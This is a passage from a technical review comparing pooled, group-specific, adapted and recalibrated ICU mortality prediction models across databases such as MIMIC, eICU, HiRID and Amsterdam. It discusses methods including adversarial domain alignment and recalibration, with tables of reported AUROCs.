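If these were the main obstacles in practice, training that gives small groups more weight should help. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested this on 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in the ICU and divided the adults into six age bands, and separately by sex and by race. Besides ordinary pooled training and a separate model for each group, they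 tried three remedies:

- They drew equal numbers of patients from each group at every training step.
- They chose the stopping point and the model settings by the result in the worst-served group instead of the average.
- They used distributionally robust optimization, which repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

In both ICU databases, ordinary pooled training performed best overall, for the worst-served group and for each group individually. This is strong evidence against the fourth premise for adult age bands, and it suggests that neglecting small groups during training did them little harm.

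The robust method can backfire partly because the loss tends to be higher where deaths are more common. In MIMIC-III, 5.6% of patients aged 18 to 29 died, compared with 18.4% of those aged 75 or over, so a method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss will tend to favour the oldest patients even if the model already predicts as well as it can for them. Pfohl and colleagues tried a version that corrects for the death rate. On a third dataset, of 212,140 admissions to Stanford's hospitals, the robust methods ranked patients less well and were worse calibrated when the groups were age bands, particularly for younger patients. The corrected version worsened performance the least.

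### Separate models and small groups

In Alves and colleagues' comparison, the unit-specific networks may have done worse than the pooled model only because they had too many weights for a few dozen deaths. Pfohl and colleagues chose either a network or a penalized logistic regression for each separate model, based on performance in validation patients, and the separate models still did not outperform the pooled one. The youngest age band in MIMIC-III had 873 patients and about 49 deaths, of which roughly 30 were available for training, so it is unsurprising that a separate model did worse there. But a separate model did not help in the oldest band either, which had 7,003 patients and nearly 1,300 deaths.

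The result is less certain for the youngest patients than for the oldest. The test set included a quarter of the 873 youngest patients, with about 12 deaths among them, so an AUROC near 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. The study could not have detected a moderate advantage for either model in this age group.

Xu and colleagues divided eICU patients by the diagnosis at admission, which is closer to the reason for a patient's risk than the name of a unit. They had 17 diagnosis groups, with between 596 and 8,512 patients each, and trained both logistic regressions with interaction terms and boosted decision trees. They compared a model trained on one diagnosis, a model trained on all patients, and an adapted model that starts from the pooled predictions and learns a correction for the diagnosis. They call the second a "source model", but its training data include patients from the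 target diagnosis, so it is a pooled model and not a transferred one. These are the AUROCs of the boosted trees for the four diagnoses they report in detail:

| Diagnosis | Patients | Deaths | Diagnosis only | Pooled | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney failure | 954 | 75 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cardiac arrest | 4,402 | 973 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Stroke | 4,860 | 514 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
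| Sepsis | 8,512 | 1,363 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The pattern matches the break-even calculation. The diagnosis-only model scored 0.03 lower in the group with 75 deaths, was level in the groups with 500 to 1,000, and scored 0.01 higher in the largest group. None of these gaps is large compared with the variation between test samples. Xu and colleagues conclude that adapted models consistently outperform diagnosis-only ones, but for boosted trees the two score the same to two decimal places in three of the four diagnoses. For logistic regression, the adapted models' advantage is a little more consistent, at 0.01 to 0.03.

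Adaptation can also make predictions worse when a group is small. In the smallest of these groups, kidney failure, the correction was learned from about 50 deaths. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.44 for the pooled logistic regression and 0.35 for the adapted one, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between test samples.

The pooled model apparently had no direct information about the diagnosis, which is not among the inputs that Xu and colleagues list. It still ranked patients within each diagnosis about as well as the models built for that diagnosis. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, meaning that the pooled model was already too good to improve much. To test this, they simulated 200 patients in a target group and 1,800 others. Two of the ten inputs had opposite effects in the target group and in the others, and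 three had the same effect in both. Adaptation clearly improved on the pooled model when the three shared inputs were weak predictors, but added little when they were strong. Concept shift therefore does little harm to ranking if most of the information lies in inputs that work the same way everywhere, which may well be true of severe physiological disturbance in adults.

The three groups that Suresh and colleagues' algorithm found should have given separate models a good chance, because they differ physiologically. To find them, a network compressed each patient's first 24 hours into 100 numbers, and a clustering method sorted the patients by those numbers. Fully separate models nevertheless did worse than the pooled network, as they did for types of unit. Separate final layers for each group gave slightly better results than full pooling:

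| Group found by the algorithm | Patients | Deaths or orders to limit treatment | Pooled | Shared network, separate final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 11,862 | 404 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| Group 1 | 6,434 | 107 | 0.811 | 0.829 |
| Group 2 | 14,390 | 1,786 | 0.814 | 0.821 |

The test set contained a fifth of the patients, so it had about 81 outcomes in group 0 and 21 in group 1. The gains in these groups are smaller than one standard error by Hanley and McNeil's formula, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' errors. With 48 hours of data, the algorithm found two groups instead of three, and the average AUROC was 0.833 with separate layers and 0.834 without.

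Suresh and colleagues warn that the pooled network's overall AUROC of 0.852 hides its lower AUROC of 0.803 in group 0, but this gap is not evidence that the network performs badly in any group. The network scored below 0.852 in all three groups because the overall AUROC also includes easy comparisons between patients from different groups. The network with separate layers also scored higher overall (0.858) than within any group (at most 0.829).

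The best support for group-specific models comes from an older literature. The 2005 review *Performance of prognostic models in critically ill cancer patients* found that general scores such as APACHE II and SAPS II tend to predict too few deaths among ICU patients with cancer, and that models built for cancer patients were better calibrated and better at ranking them. Changing the intercept could correct the underprediction but not the poorer ranking, so the finding supports the third and fourth premises for points scores. These scores have one fixed set of weights, and the break-even calculation predicts that such rigid pooled models will fail. The finding is weaker evidence about trees or networks that have cancer as an input.

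### Calibration and alarm thresholds

Pooled models look worse on calibration than on ranking patients by risk. Xu and colleagues found that adapted models generally had a smaller average gap between predicted and observed risk than pooled ones, especially among logistic regressions. However, they recalibrated the adapted and diagnosis-only models within each diagnosis and the pooled model on all patients together. A hospital could just as easily recalibrate a pooled model within each diagnosis. The comparison therefore shows that some local adjustment is worthwhile, but not that the adapted models' larger correction was necessary.

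The difference matters when a hospital turns predicted risks into alarms. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold for each diagnosis at its own death rate. Among stroke patients, the pooled trees then caught 63% of deaths and the adapted trees 76%, although both had an AUROC of 0.90. Among kidney failure patients, the pooled trees caught more deaths than the adapted trees (80% versus 69%) but also raised more false alarms.

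In the Stanford data, the only improvement from separate models was better calibration for the two youngest age bands. The pooled model's average calibration error for patients aged 18 to 29 was 0.63 percentage points, nearly as large as their 0.69% death rate. A separate model reduced that error by 0.30 points, and one for patients aged 30 to 44 reduced theirs by 0.27 points. Patients under 45 accounted for only about a tenth of all deaths in the data, which may be why the pooled model fitted them poorly. Pfohl and colleagues did not test whether recalibrating the pooled model within each age band would have worked as well.

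This supports the third premise, though the evidence comes from all adult hospital admissions rather than intensive care. In the two ICU databases, where the death rate was at least 5.6% even in the youngest age band, the pooled model was also the best calibrated in every band.

Suresh and colleagues found that separate final layers gave the largest practical gain when the detection rate was held fixed. With each group's threshold set to catch 80% of the deaths and treatment-limiting orders, the false alarm rate among survivors in group 0 fell from 26.8% to 21.4%. With a single threshold for all patients, 22.8% of the alarms from the network with separate layers were correct, against 23.1% for the pooled network. A hospital would therefore lose the benefit if it used separate layers but kept one threshold.

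### When added patients do harm

Training on more patients reduces the noise in a model, but patients from elsewhere also make the data less representative of the group the model will serve. Shen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between scale and distribution shift. Adding one hospital's patients to another's training data raised the AUROC by 0.08 in one case, but adding the same hospital's patients lowered it by 0.01 in another.

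They then asked whether a developer can tell in advance which data to add. Their method trains a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more confidently it can do so, the more the hospitals differ. This score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC on transfer, better than any comparison of demographics but still a weak guide. For one hospital, they compared three ways of adding data to a logistic regression:

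| Training data | AUROC at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of all hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

If each hospital contributes 1,500 patients, adding data from three other hospitals to one hospital's own halves the standard error of a coefficient, but other hospitals' patients then carry three quarters of the weight. By the break-even formula, with a death rate of 5 to 10%, adding them does harm if the true coefficients differ by more than about 0.10 to 0.14. Differences of that size between hospitals are plausible, so the drop to 0.826 may not be due to chance.

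The changes in the table could be due to chance, however. At most of these hospitals, a test set of 400 patients has 20 to 40 deaths, which gives a single AUROC a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. Shen and colleagues averaged 25 runs, which reduces the noise, but the changes are still small. They reported this comparison in detail for only two hospitals. At the other one, a recurrent network improved slightly even when data from the three least similar hospitals were added, which fits the expectation that mixed data harm flexible models less.

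Adding data from the three most similar hospitals had inconsistent effects on smaller groups within a hospital. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital and fell from 0.750 to 0.500 at another. Such groups contain few patients, as Shen and colleagues note, so these changes are weak evidence in either direction.

### How many patients outside data are worth

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) measured the value of outside data as an equivalent number of local patients. They combined nine ICU databases with about 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China. For each database, they trained boosted trees on other databases, then asked how many local patients a model trained from scratch would need to do equally well.

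For five of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The outside data stopped helping once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. Between these extremes, the best model was trained on the outside data and then adjusted to the local patients. If the same figures hold for types of unit, a single cardiac surgery unit with 1,000 patients a year would spend many years in the range where outside data help.

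For a paediatric ICU in Zhejiang, China, the outside data were worth only about 100 local patients for predicting blood lactate or creatinine. In the one-coefficient calculation, a very large outside dataset is worth s²/Δ² local patients. With s at 2, a value of 100 corresponds to a difference Δ of 0.2 between the groups, and the values of 1,500 to 15,000 for most of the other databases correspond to differences of 0.05 to 0.02. By this rough measure, the children differed from the other databases about four to twelve times as much as most of those databases differed from each other.

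This is good evidence for the second premise in children, but creatinine is an unfavourable test because children have less muscle to produce it. The typical level was about 0.7 mg/dL in the Chinese children and 1.1 to 1.3 in the main databases. The tasks were to predict lactate, creatinine, kidney injury and circulatory failure, not death, and the Chinese unit also differed from the others in country, equipment and record keeping. Londschien and colleagues left the children out of the outside training data because they reasoned that a developer of an adult model would do the same. So the result is again about transfer, and a model trained on adults and children together, with age as an input, might have done much better.

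### Pooled foundation models

The largest pooled models are foundation models for intensive care. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes ICareFM, which learned from 650,000 ICU stays in the United States, several European countries and China. Its developers tested it on hospitals and tasks that were not in the training data. Londschien and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ICareFM, report that it performs as well at a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand local patients. They also report a scaling law from the same project, in which quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. Outside records therefore help, but their benefit diminishes much faster than that of a group's own records.

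*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports a similar limit. Its researchers pretrained networks on unlabelled records from two of three databases (MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU), then adjusted them to predict mortality using 100 to 9,506 patients from the third. The pretrained networks beat ordinary ones mainly when there were fewer than 5,000 patients. Because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap, pretraining on one may make the other an easier test than a new hospital would be. Londschien and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the part of MIMIC-III recorded before 2008.

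These projects mostly divide their results by hospital, database or task. In *PULSE-ICU*, Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) adapted one pretrained model to 18 tasks, including mortality, and found that it performed well across the types of task. *TWICE* (2026) describes a model that simulates how an ICU patient's condition will develop. Its developers tested it on 5,000 adult stays from each of MIMIC-IV and eICU and scored the results by site. A model can perform well on average at a new site but poorly in the site's smallest unit, and a test on adults doesn't show how a model performs in infants. A children's hospital that wants to use one of these models would have to test it against a model trained on its own patients, and Londschien and colleagues' figure of 100 patients suggests that the local model could be competitive even in a small unit.

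## Adapting a shared model to each group

A pooled model can rank patients well and still give the wrong risks in one group, as it did for the youngest patients in the Stanford data. A hospital can adjust the shared model with data from that group instead of training a separate one. If the adjustment helps, that supports the premise that pooled models lose accuracy, but it doesn't show that group-specific models do better, because the adapted model still depends on data from other groups.

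| Method | Data it needs from the target group | Shift it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | The model's predictions and the number of deaths | Prevalence shift; a constant offset in the readings |
| New intercept and slope | The model's predictions and each patient's outcome | Also risks that are too extreme or too close to the average |
| Instance weighting | Inputs only | Covariate shift, if the model is misspecified |
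| Fine-tuning | Inputs and outcomes | Any, given enough deaths |
| Shared network with one output per group | Inputs and outcomes, during the original training | Prevalence shift and much concept shift |
| Adversarial alignment | Inputs only | Covariate shift and some measurement shift, if death rates are similar |

### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the model's weights alone and corrects its output:

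logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

With b fixed at 1, only the intercept, a, changes. The analyst chooses a so that the corrected risks add up to the number of deaths in the group. The prevalence correction has the same form, but the analyst calculates a from the two death rates alone.

Estimating the slope b as well as the intercept requires each patient's outcome. With an intercept of zero, a slope below 1 moves predicted risks towards 50%. In Luijken and colleagues' simulation, noisier readings lowered the calibration slope to 0.38. That slope would change a predicted 90% to 70% and a predicted 10% to 30%.

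As with the French re-estimation of SAPS II, the group's AUROC stays the same as long as b is positive. The overall AUROC can rise, because correcting each group separately changes how patients in different groups rank against each other.

Recalibration also can't repair concept shift, because a correction to the output can't give the ventilator a smaller weight after heart surgery.

### Weighting the source patients

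In instance weighting, the hospital retrains the model on the source patients, giving more weight to those who resemble the target group. To set the weights, it first trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their inputs. If the groups are equally large and the classifier gives a source patient an 80% chance of belonging to the target group, that patient's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The method needs no outcomes from the target group.

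Reweighting the training patients to match the target unit makes the model noisier. If 5% of 10,000 medical patients are cold, and half the patients in a heart surgery unit are, each cold medical patient gets a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 0.53. The effective number of patients, (Σw)²/Σw², is then about 1,900. If a flexible model already predicts risk correctly for cold patients, reweighting reduces the effective number of patients by about four fifths with no benefit.

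### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on patients from the target group. Because training starts from the old weights and usually takes small steps, the network stays close to the original where the new data provide little information. This works like the penalty in the pooled regression that keeps a group's weights near those of the other groups.

A developer can also freeze some layers, which means that training leaves their weights as they were. *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction* (2024), which a Calgary-led team published, describes a common procedure:

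1. Train a network on the source group.
2. Replace its last hidden layer with a new one that has random weights.
3. Freeze every other layer and train the new one on target patients.
4. Unfreeze everything and train the whole network once more.

Step 3 keeps the random layer's large early errors from disturbing the weights below it.

Fine-tuning can correct concept shift and measurement shift because it can change how the network combines its inputs. But each adjustable weight needs data, and there are few deaths to learn from. Freezing some layers reduces the number of weights to set, but the frozen layers must already describe the new patients well enough. Alves and colleagues' results do not reliably show which layers to freeze.

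### One shared network with an output for each group

A multi-task model trains on all groups at once. A shared body f turns each patient's record into a short list of features, and each group g has its own output layer h_g that turns the features into a risk. Training minimizes the total loss

Σ_g Σ_(i in g) loss( h_g(f(x_i)), y_i )

The shared network f is trained on all patients, while each output layer h_g is trained only on patients in group g. If f produces 16 features, each output layer has 17 weights, including the intercept. For a unit with 50 deaths, this means fitting 17 weights to the unit's own data instead of tens of thousands.

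The separate outputs can adjust for different death rates and for features whose meaning differs between groups. For example, being on a ventilator indicates less danger after heart surgery. The outputs can't recover information that the shared body has discarded, and because most training patients come from the large groups, the body may drop a measurement that matters only in a small one. Suresh and colleagues used networks of this kind, which outperformed a pooled network at 24 hours but not at 48.

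A new group has no output layer, so the hospital must either borrow another group's or train one.

### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment tries to make the groups indistinguishable inside the network, so that what it learned about outcomes in one group also applies in another. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, gave the method its standard form. The network has three parts:

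- a feature extractor, which turns a patient's record into features;
- an outcome classifier, which predicts death from the features;
- a group classifier, which predicts from the same features whether the patient belongs to the source or the target group.

With n_S source patients and n_T target patients, the objective is

E = (1/n_S) Σ_source L_outcome − c × [ (1/n_S) Σ_source L_group + (1/n_T) Σ_target L_group ]

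L_outcome and L_group are the losses of the two classifiers, and c sets the weight given to alignment. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the outcome classifier to make E small, and the group classifier to make E large. The group classifier therefore learns to tell the groups apart as well as it can, while the extractor moves towards features that make the groups indistinguishable.

Ordinary training software can do both at once with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the group classifier. The layer passes the features through unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient used to update the extractor's weights by −c, so changes that would have helped the group classifier hinder it instead.

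Purushotham and colleagues built VRADA on this objective. Its extractor is a recurrent network that is also trained to reconstruct the patient's measurements, which adds a third loss to E. VRADA outperformed simpler models in early tests, but not in Ozyurt and colleagues' larger experiment.

The method needs no outcomes from the target group, which is its main attraction in fields where labels are expensive. This matters less in intensive care, because a hospital nearly always knows which of its patients died, and a method that does not use these outcomes leaves out the most useful information the hospital has about the group.

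### The bound behind alignment

The theoretical case for alignment is a bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues. It concerns models that give a yes-or-no prediction, and ε stands for the share of patients a model gets wrong. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow, it reads

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ*

The error of a model h in the target group is at most its error in the source group, plus a measure of how different the two groups' inputs are (½d), plus the combined error of h*, the best single model for both groups. Both h and h* come from the same family, such as all networks of a given size. The term ½d is the largest difference between the groups in how often two models from that family disagree.

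The proof takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong about a target patient, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target group.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d above their rate of disagreement in the source group.
3. If the two models disagree about a source patient, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

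Adding these up gives the bound, with λ* = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

Analysts can't usually compute d, so they estimate it by training a classifier to tell the groups apart. Ganin and colleagues use d ≈ 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, e = 0.5 and the estimate is 0. Adversarial alignment is meant to reduce d towards 0 while keeping ε_S small.

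The bound is very loose for ICU groups. If a classifier could tell heart surgery patients from medical ones with a 5% error rate, d would be about 1.8. The bound would then allow an error rate in the surgical unit up to 90 percentage points above the medical one, while predicting survival for everybody is wrong for only 4.9% of the surgical patients. Alignment can make d small, but the bound's usefulness then depends on λ*, which can't be measured without outcomes from the target group.

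### Why unequal death rates defeat alignment

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that alignment can itself make λ* large. Their counterexample can be restated in terms of body temperature. Suppose medical patients have temperatures between 37 and 39 °C and die if they are above 38 °C. Heart surgery patients have temperatures between 35 and 37 °C and die if they are below 36 °C. A single rule that predicts death below 36 °C or above 38 °C is correct for every patient in both groups.

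Suppose we align the groups by recording how far each patient is above the group's lowest temperature. Both groups then range evenly from 0 to 2, and no classifier can tell them apart. But at a value of 1.5, medical patients die and surgical patients survive. Any prediction a model makes from a given value is wrong in exactly one of the groups, so its error rates in the two groups add up to 100%.

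That example depends on an unlucky choice of features, but Zhao and colleagues' more general objection applies whenever death rates differ between groups. Suppose 186 of 1,000 patients in the medical unit die, compared with 49 of 1,000 in the heart surgery unit, and a network has found a feature, "severe", that marks exactly the patients who will die. A severe patient is nearly four times as likely to come from the medical unit as from the heart surgery unit, so the feature helps predict the group and the alignment term penalizes it.

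To satisfy that term fully, the network has to mark the same number of patients as severe in both units. Marking 186 in each is wrong for 137 surgical patients who survive, while marking 49 misses 137 medical patients who die. Any number in between splits the 137 errors between the units. The outcome classifier trains only on source patients, so if the medical unit is the source, the errors will tend to fall on the surgical unit.

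The same reasoning covers any pair of groups. With perfect alignment, the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the death rates. For the adults and children in the VRADA study (13.8% and 20.1%), that is 6.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound that also covers partial alignment:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the groups' death rates, and D_Z is the same distance between their features. The bound applies when D_Y is larger than D_Z. For the medical and surgical units, it guarantees only that the combined error is at least 1.7 points under perfect alignment, so it is far from tight, as the paper notes.

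They also trained adversarial networks to recognize images of digits from one collection after learning from another, where the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source collection kept rising. A developer without outcomes from the target group would not see the fall.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes reweighting the source patients before alignment so that their death rate matches the target group's. In the example, each medical patient who died would count 0.26 times and each survivor 1.17 times. The perfect feature would then satisfy the alignment term, because it would mark 4.9% of patients in both groups. On standard image tasks, reweighted versions of three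 alignment methods outperformed the originals, with the largest gains where the class frequencies differed most.

Calculating the weights requires the target group's death rate, which the method can estimate without that group's outcomes. Suppose a model flags 70% of the medical patients who die and 15% of those who survive. If it flags 17.7% of surgical patients, their death rate π solves 0.70π + 0.15(1 − π) = 0.177, which gives 4.9%. This assumes that the flagging rates are the same in both units. If the true surgical death rate were 4.9% but the model flagged 20% of surgical survivors, because so many arrive on a ventilator, the estimate would be 13.5%. A hospital that has counted its surgical deaths can skip this step, but it must still assume that survivors have the same distribution of features in both units, and that patients who die do too.

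Reweighting by outcome is harder when the outcome is a number, such as length of stay. *COD* (2024) raises the same objection to plain alignment for such tasks and notes that the usual class-by-class corrections do not apply.

Alignment can also mix differences in record keeping into the shared features. Khoshnevisan and Chi argue that alignment should leave out features that reflect local practice, such as how often staff take vital signs. Their network learns one set of features shared by both hospital systems and a separate set for each, with a penalty that keeps the two kinds from overlapping. It predicted septic shock 48 hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.757 for VRADA, 0.749 for a pooled network and 0.742 to 0.749 for their own version with full alignment. The lead over pooling is about one standard deviation across runs. Fine-tuned networks scored 0.729 and 0.754, but the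 test patients came equally from both systems, which puts a model tuned to one of them at a disadvantage.

### Methods that aim at unseen groups

Some methods try to produce a model that works in a new group without any data from it. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five of them on their four ICU databases, training on three and testing on the fourth. CORAL matches the averages and correlations of the network's features across the training databases. VREx penalizes differences in loss between them, and Fishr penalizes differences in how their patients would change the weights. MLDG holds out one training database at each step as practice for an unseen one. GroupDRO is the robust optimization that Pfohl and colleagues tried on age bands, applied here to databases. These are the AUROCs for death in the ICU:

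| Training method | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| VREx | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Fishr | 0.803 | 0.679 | 0.803 | 0.690 |
| MLDG | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.820 | 0.837 |
| GroupDRO | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.848 |

A network trained on HiRID's own patients scored 0.842, which was 0.051 higher than a network trained in the ordinary way on the other three databases. The special methods closed at most 0.010 of that gap. Across mortality, kidney injury and sepsis, GroupDRO was the only one that never did significantly worse than ordinary training, and it did significantly better in two of twelve tests. With a threshold of p < 0.1, one or two such results could be chance. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury in HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in each of the other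 three databases.

The models trained without data from the test hospital often predicted too many deaths or complications, even when they ranked patients well. None of the five methods replaces a local calibration check.

Gardner and colleagues found a similar result on a wider range of data. Their TableShift benchmark compares 19 methods, including adversarial alignment, on 15 prediction tasks ranging from loan repayment to sepsis. In the ICU mortality task, the best ordinary model was 6.3 percentage points less accurate on patients whose type of health insurance was absent from the training data. No method removed the gaps between training groups and new groups, and those that narrowed them mostly did so by performing worse on the training groups, not better on the new ones.

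The gap was larger where the frequency of the outcome differed more between groups (correlation 0.70). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because accuracy depends on how common the outcome is. A model that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate where 5% die and 80% accurate where 20% die. TableShift includes only tasks in which good models had already shown a significant gap, so it can't be used to estimate how often models lose accuracy on transfer. It is better evidence that special training rarely restores the lost accuracy.

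### A Boston model in three other databases

Adaptation works much better when outcomes from the new hospital are available, at least for ranking patients. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, tested the PADS system, whose mortality model they had trained on MIMIC-IV. The model is a recurrent network that uses the last 48 hours of the stay and has 16 inputs, mostly the variables of the SOFA score. They applied it unchanged, retrained all or part of it on each database, and trained new networks from scratch. Results of training from scratch depend on the random starting weights, so the table gives the median of four or five runs.

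| Database | Stays | Unchanged | From scratch | Final layers retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 31,160 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| eICU | 77,832 | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.931 | 0.955 |
| HiRID | 9,150 | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Amsterdam | 8,262 | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.974 |

These AUROCs are not comparable with the 0.80 to 0.87 of models that use data from the first day. In the last 48 hours of a stay, patients who die are usually deteriorating and survivors are usually well enough to leave, so the two groups are easier to tell apart than at any earlier point. When Pardo and colleagues moved the window 24 hours earlier, the retrained networks scored 0.824 to 0.906, and when they moved it 72 hours earlier, 0.729 to 0.789. They state that the model is not an early warning system.

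The unchanged model did no better than chance in Amsterdam, which supports the premise that transferred models lose accuracy. Pardo and colleagues attribute the failure to real differences between the hospitals, since they had checked that the units of measurement matched. Those differences are probably not the whole explanation, because Rockenschaub and colleagues' networks reached 0.819 in Amsterdam without training on any of its patients, and Pardo and colleagues cite an earlier model that scored about 0.87 there unchanged. Input scaling may also have contributed. The unchanged model kept the Boston scaling, while every retrained model used scaling from local data. Nobody tried the Boston weights with Amsterdam scaling, a fix that would need no outcome data.

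Starting from the Boston weights raised AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.015 over starting from scratch in the three external databases. The clearer benefit was stability. One run from scratch failed in each of MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, with AUROCs of 0.610, 0.773 and 0.714, while none failed in Amsterdam, where deaths were most common. A hospital would notice a failed run on its validation patients and could train again, so the added stability is more a convenience than a gain in accuracy.

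In Amsterdam, retraining only the final layers produced a score 0.048 lower than retraining the whole network, while retraining only the recurrent layer produced almost the same score (0.973 against 0.974). The recurrent layer holds about 47,000 of the network's 49,000 weights. A database with thousands of stays has enough data to retrain that many weights, but a unit with 50 deaths probably has too little.

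Retraining did not fix calibration. The calibration slope was between 2.78 and 3.53 in all four databases, so the predicted risks were far too close together. In MIMIC-IV, with a slope of 3.53 and an intercept of 3.52, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 97%, and a predicted 10% to about 1.4%. Part of the reason is probably that training gave deaths extra weight because they are rare, which distorts probabilities. Whatever the cause, the model still needs recalibration after fine-tuning.

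PADS also predicts discharge within 48 hours, but the Boston weights helped little with this task, since networks trained from scratch on local data did about as well as fine-tuned ones. Discharge timing depends on free beds and local habits as well as physiology, so concept shift between hospitals is to be expected.

All of these comparisons are between hospitals, so PADS doesn't show how a model adapts from medical to surgical patients or from adults to children. The study also included no pooled model.

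### Fine-tuning with few local patients

The Calgary-led study simulated a shortage of local data. The researchers trained networks on 39,317 patients from 15 ICUs in Alberta, then fine-tuned them on 1% to 100% of the MIMIC-III training patients. The inputs were 104 summaries of the first 24 hours, and the main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors classified correctly.

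Across four outcomes, the fine-tuned networks beat models trained from scratch in 45 of 56 comparisons. For death within 30 days, they beat both a logistic regression and a new network when given 1 to 50% of the data, but the new network did better with 75% or more. Londschien and colleagues found the same pattern with outside ICU data, which stopped helping once a hospital had enough patients of its own.

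Fine-tuning helped only slightly with the smallest sample, 1% of the data (about 250 patients, about 30 of whom died). Balanced accuracy was 0.674 for the fine-tuned network (interval 0.576 to 0.708) and 0.664 for the new one. The logistic regression reached only 0.582, but it often had the higher AUROC, so it often ranked patients better. Its low balanced accuracy came from a badly placed cut-off, which could have been changed without retraining the model.

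The study didn't measure calibration, and it resampled its training data to contain equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Its predicted risks would therefore need correcting before a hospital could use them as probabilities.

### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration is enough when the model ranks the group's patients about as well as a model fitted to them would, and its predicted risks are consistently too high, consistently too low, or uniformly too extreme. SAPS II came close to meeting these conditions after heart surgery in the Netherlands, where it predicted far too many deaths but ranked patients well. A hospital can check ranking with Nieboer and colleagues' refitted AUROC. If this is hardly higher than the model's own AUROC on held-out patients, fine-tuning will help little.

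Recalibration also takes few resources. Pardo and colleagues recommend that a hospital's own data team fit the intercept and slope on 6 to 12 months of local admissions, which requires no access to the network's weights or training data.

In small groups, the number of deaths limits how precisely a correction can be estimated. With ten deaths, the intercept in the earlier example had a margin of error of ±0.68, so the corrected odds could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The intercept's standard error is about 0.35, so if the model's odds were originally off by less than a factor of 1.4, correcting them would on average make them worse. The slope is no easier to estimate, and with ten deaths a model whose true slope is 1 could easily appear to have a slope of 0.5 or 1.5.

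A compromise is to apply only part of the correction. For example, a unit with ten deaths might have an estimated intercept of −0.70 with a standard error of 0.35, in a hospital where unit intercepts have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The usual shrinkage formula multiplies the estimate by 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.35²) = 0.67, so the unit would use −0.47. As deaths accumulate, the factor approaches 1.

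Death rates also change over time. If a heart surgery unit recalibrates its model when its death rate is 4.9% and then starts taking emergency cases, the rate might rise to 8%. Unless the model's inputs capture the extra risk, the unit will see about 1.6 times as many deaths as the model predicts. Pardo and colleagues advise checking calibration every quarter on recent patients and refitting if, for example, the observed-to-expected ratio leaves the range 0.8 to 1.25.

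That rule suits a large ICU better than a small unit. A unit with 49 deaths a year has about 12 in a quarter, so chance alone would put a perfectly calibrated model outside the range in a third to two fifths of checks, and the unit would keep refitting its model to noise. Using the last 12 months of data at each check would reduce false alarms to about one check in ten, but a real change would take longer to show.

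Frequent refitting also creates a problem for hospitals that use predictions to compare units. Refitting the intercept for a unit makes its predicted deaths equal its observed deaths, so its standardized mortality ratio becomes 1 whatever the quality of its care. A hospital therefore needs to keep an uncorrected version of the model, or one calibrated on many hospitals, to judge its own performance.
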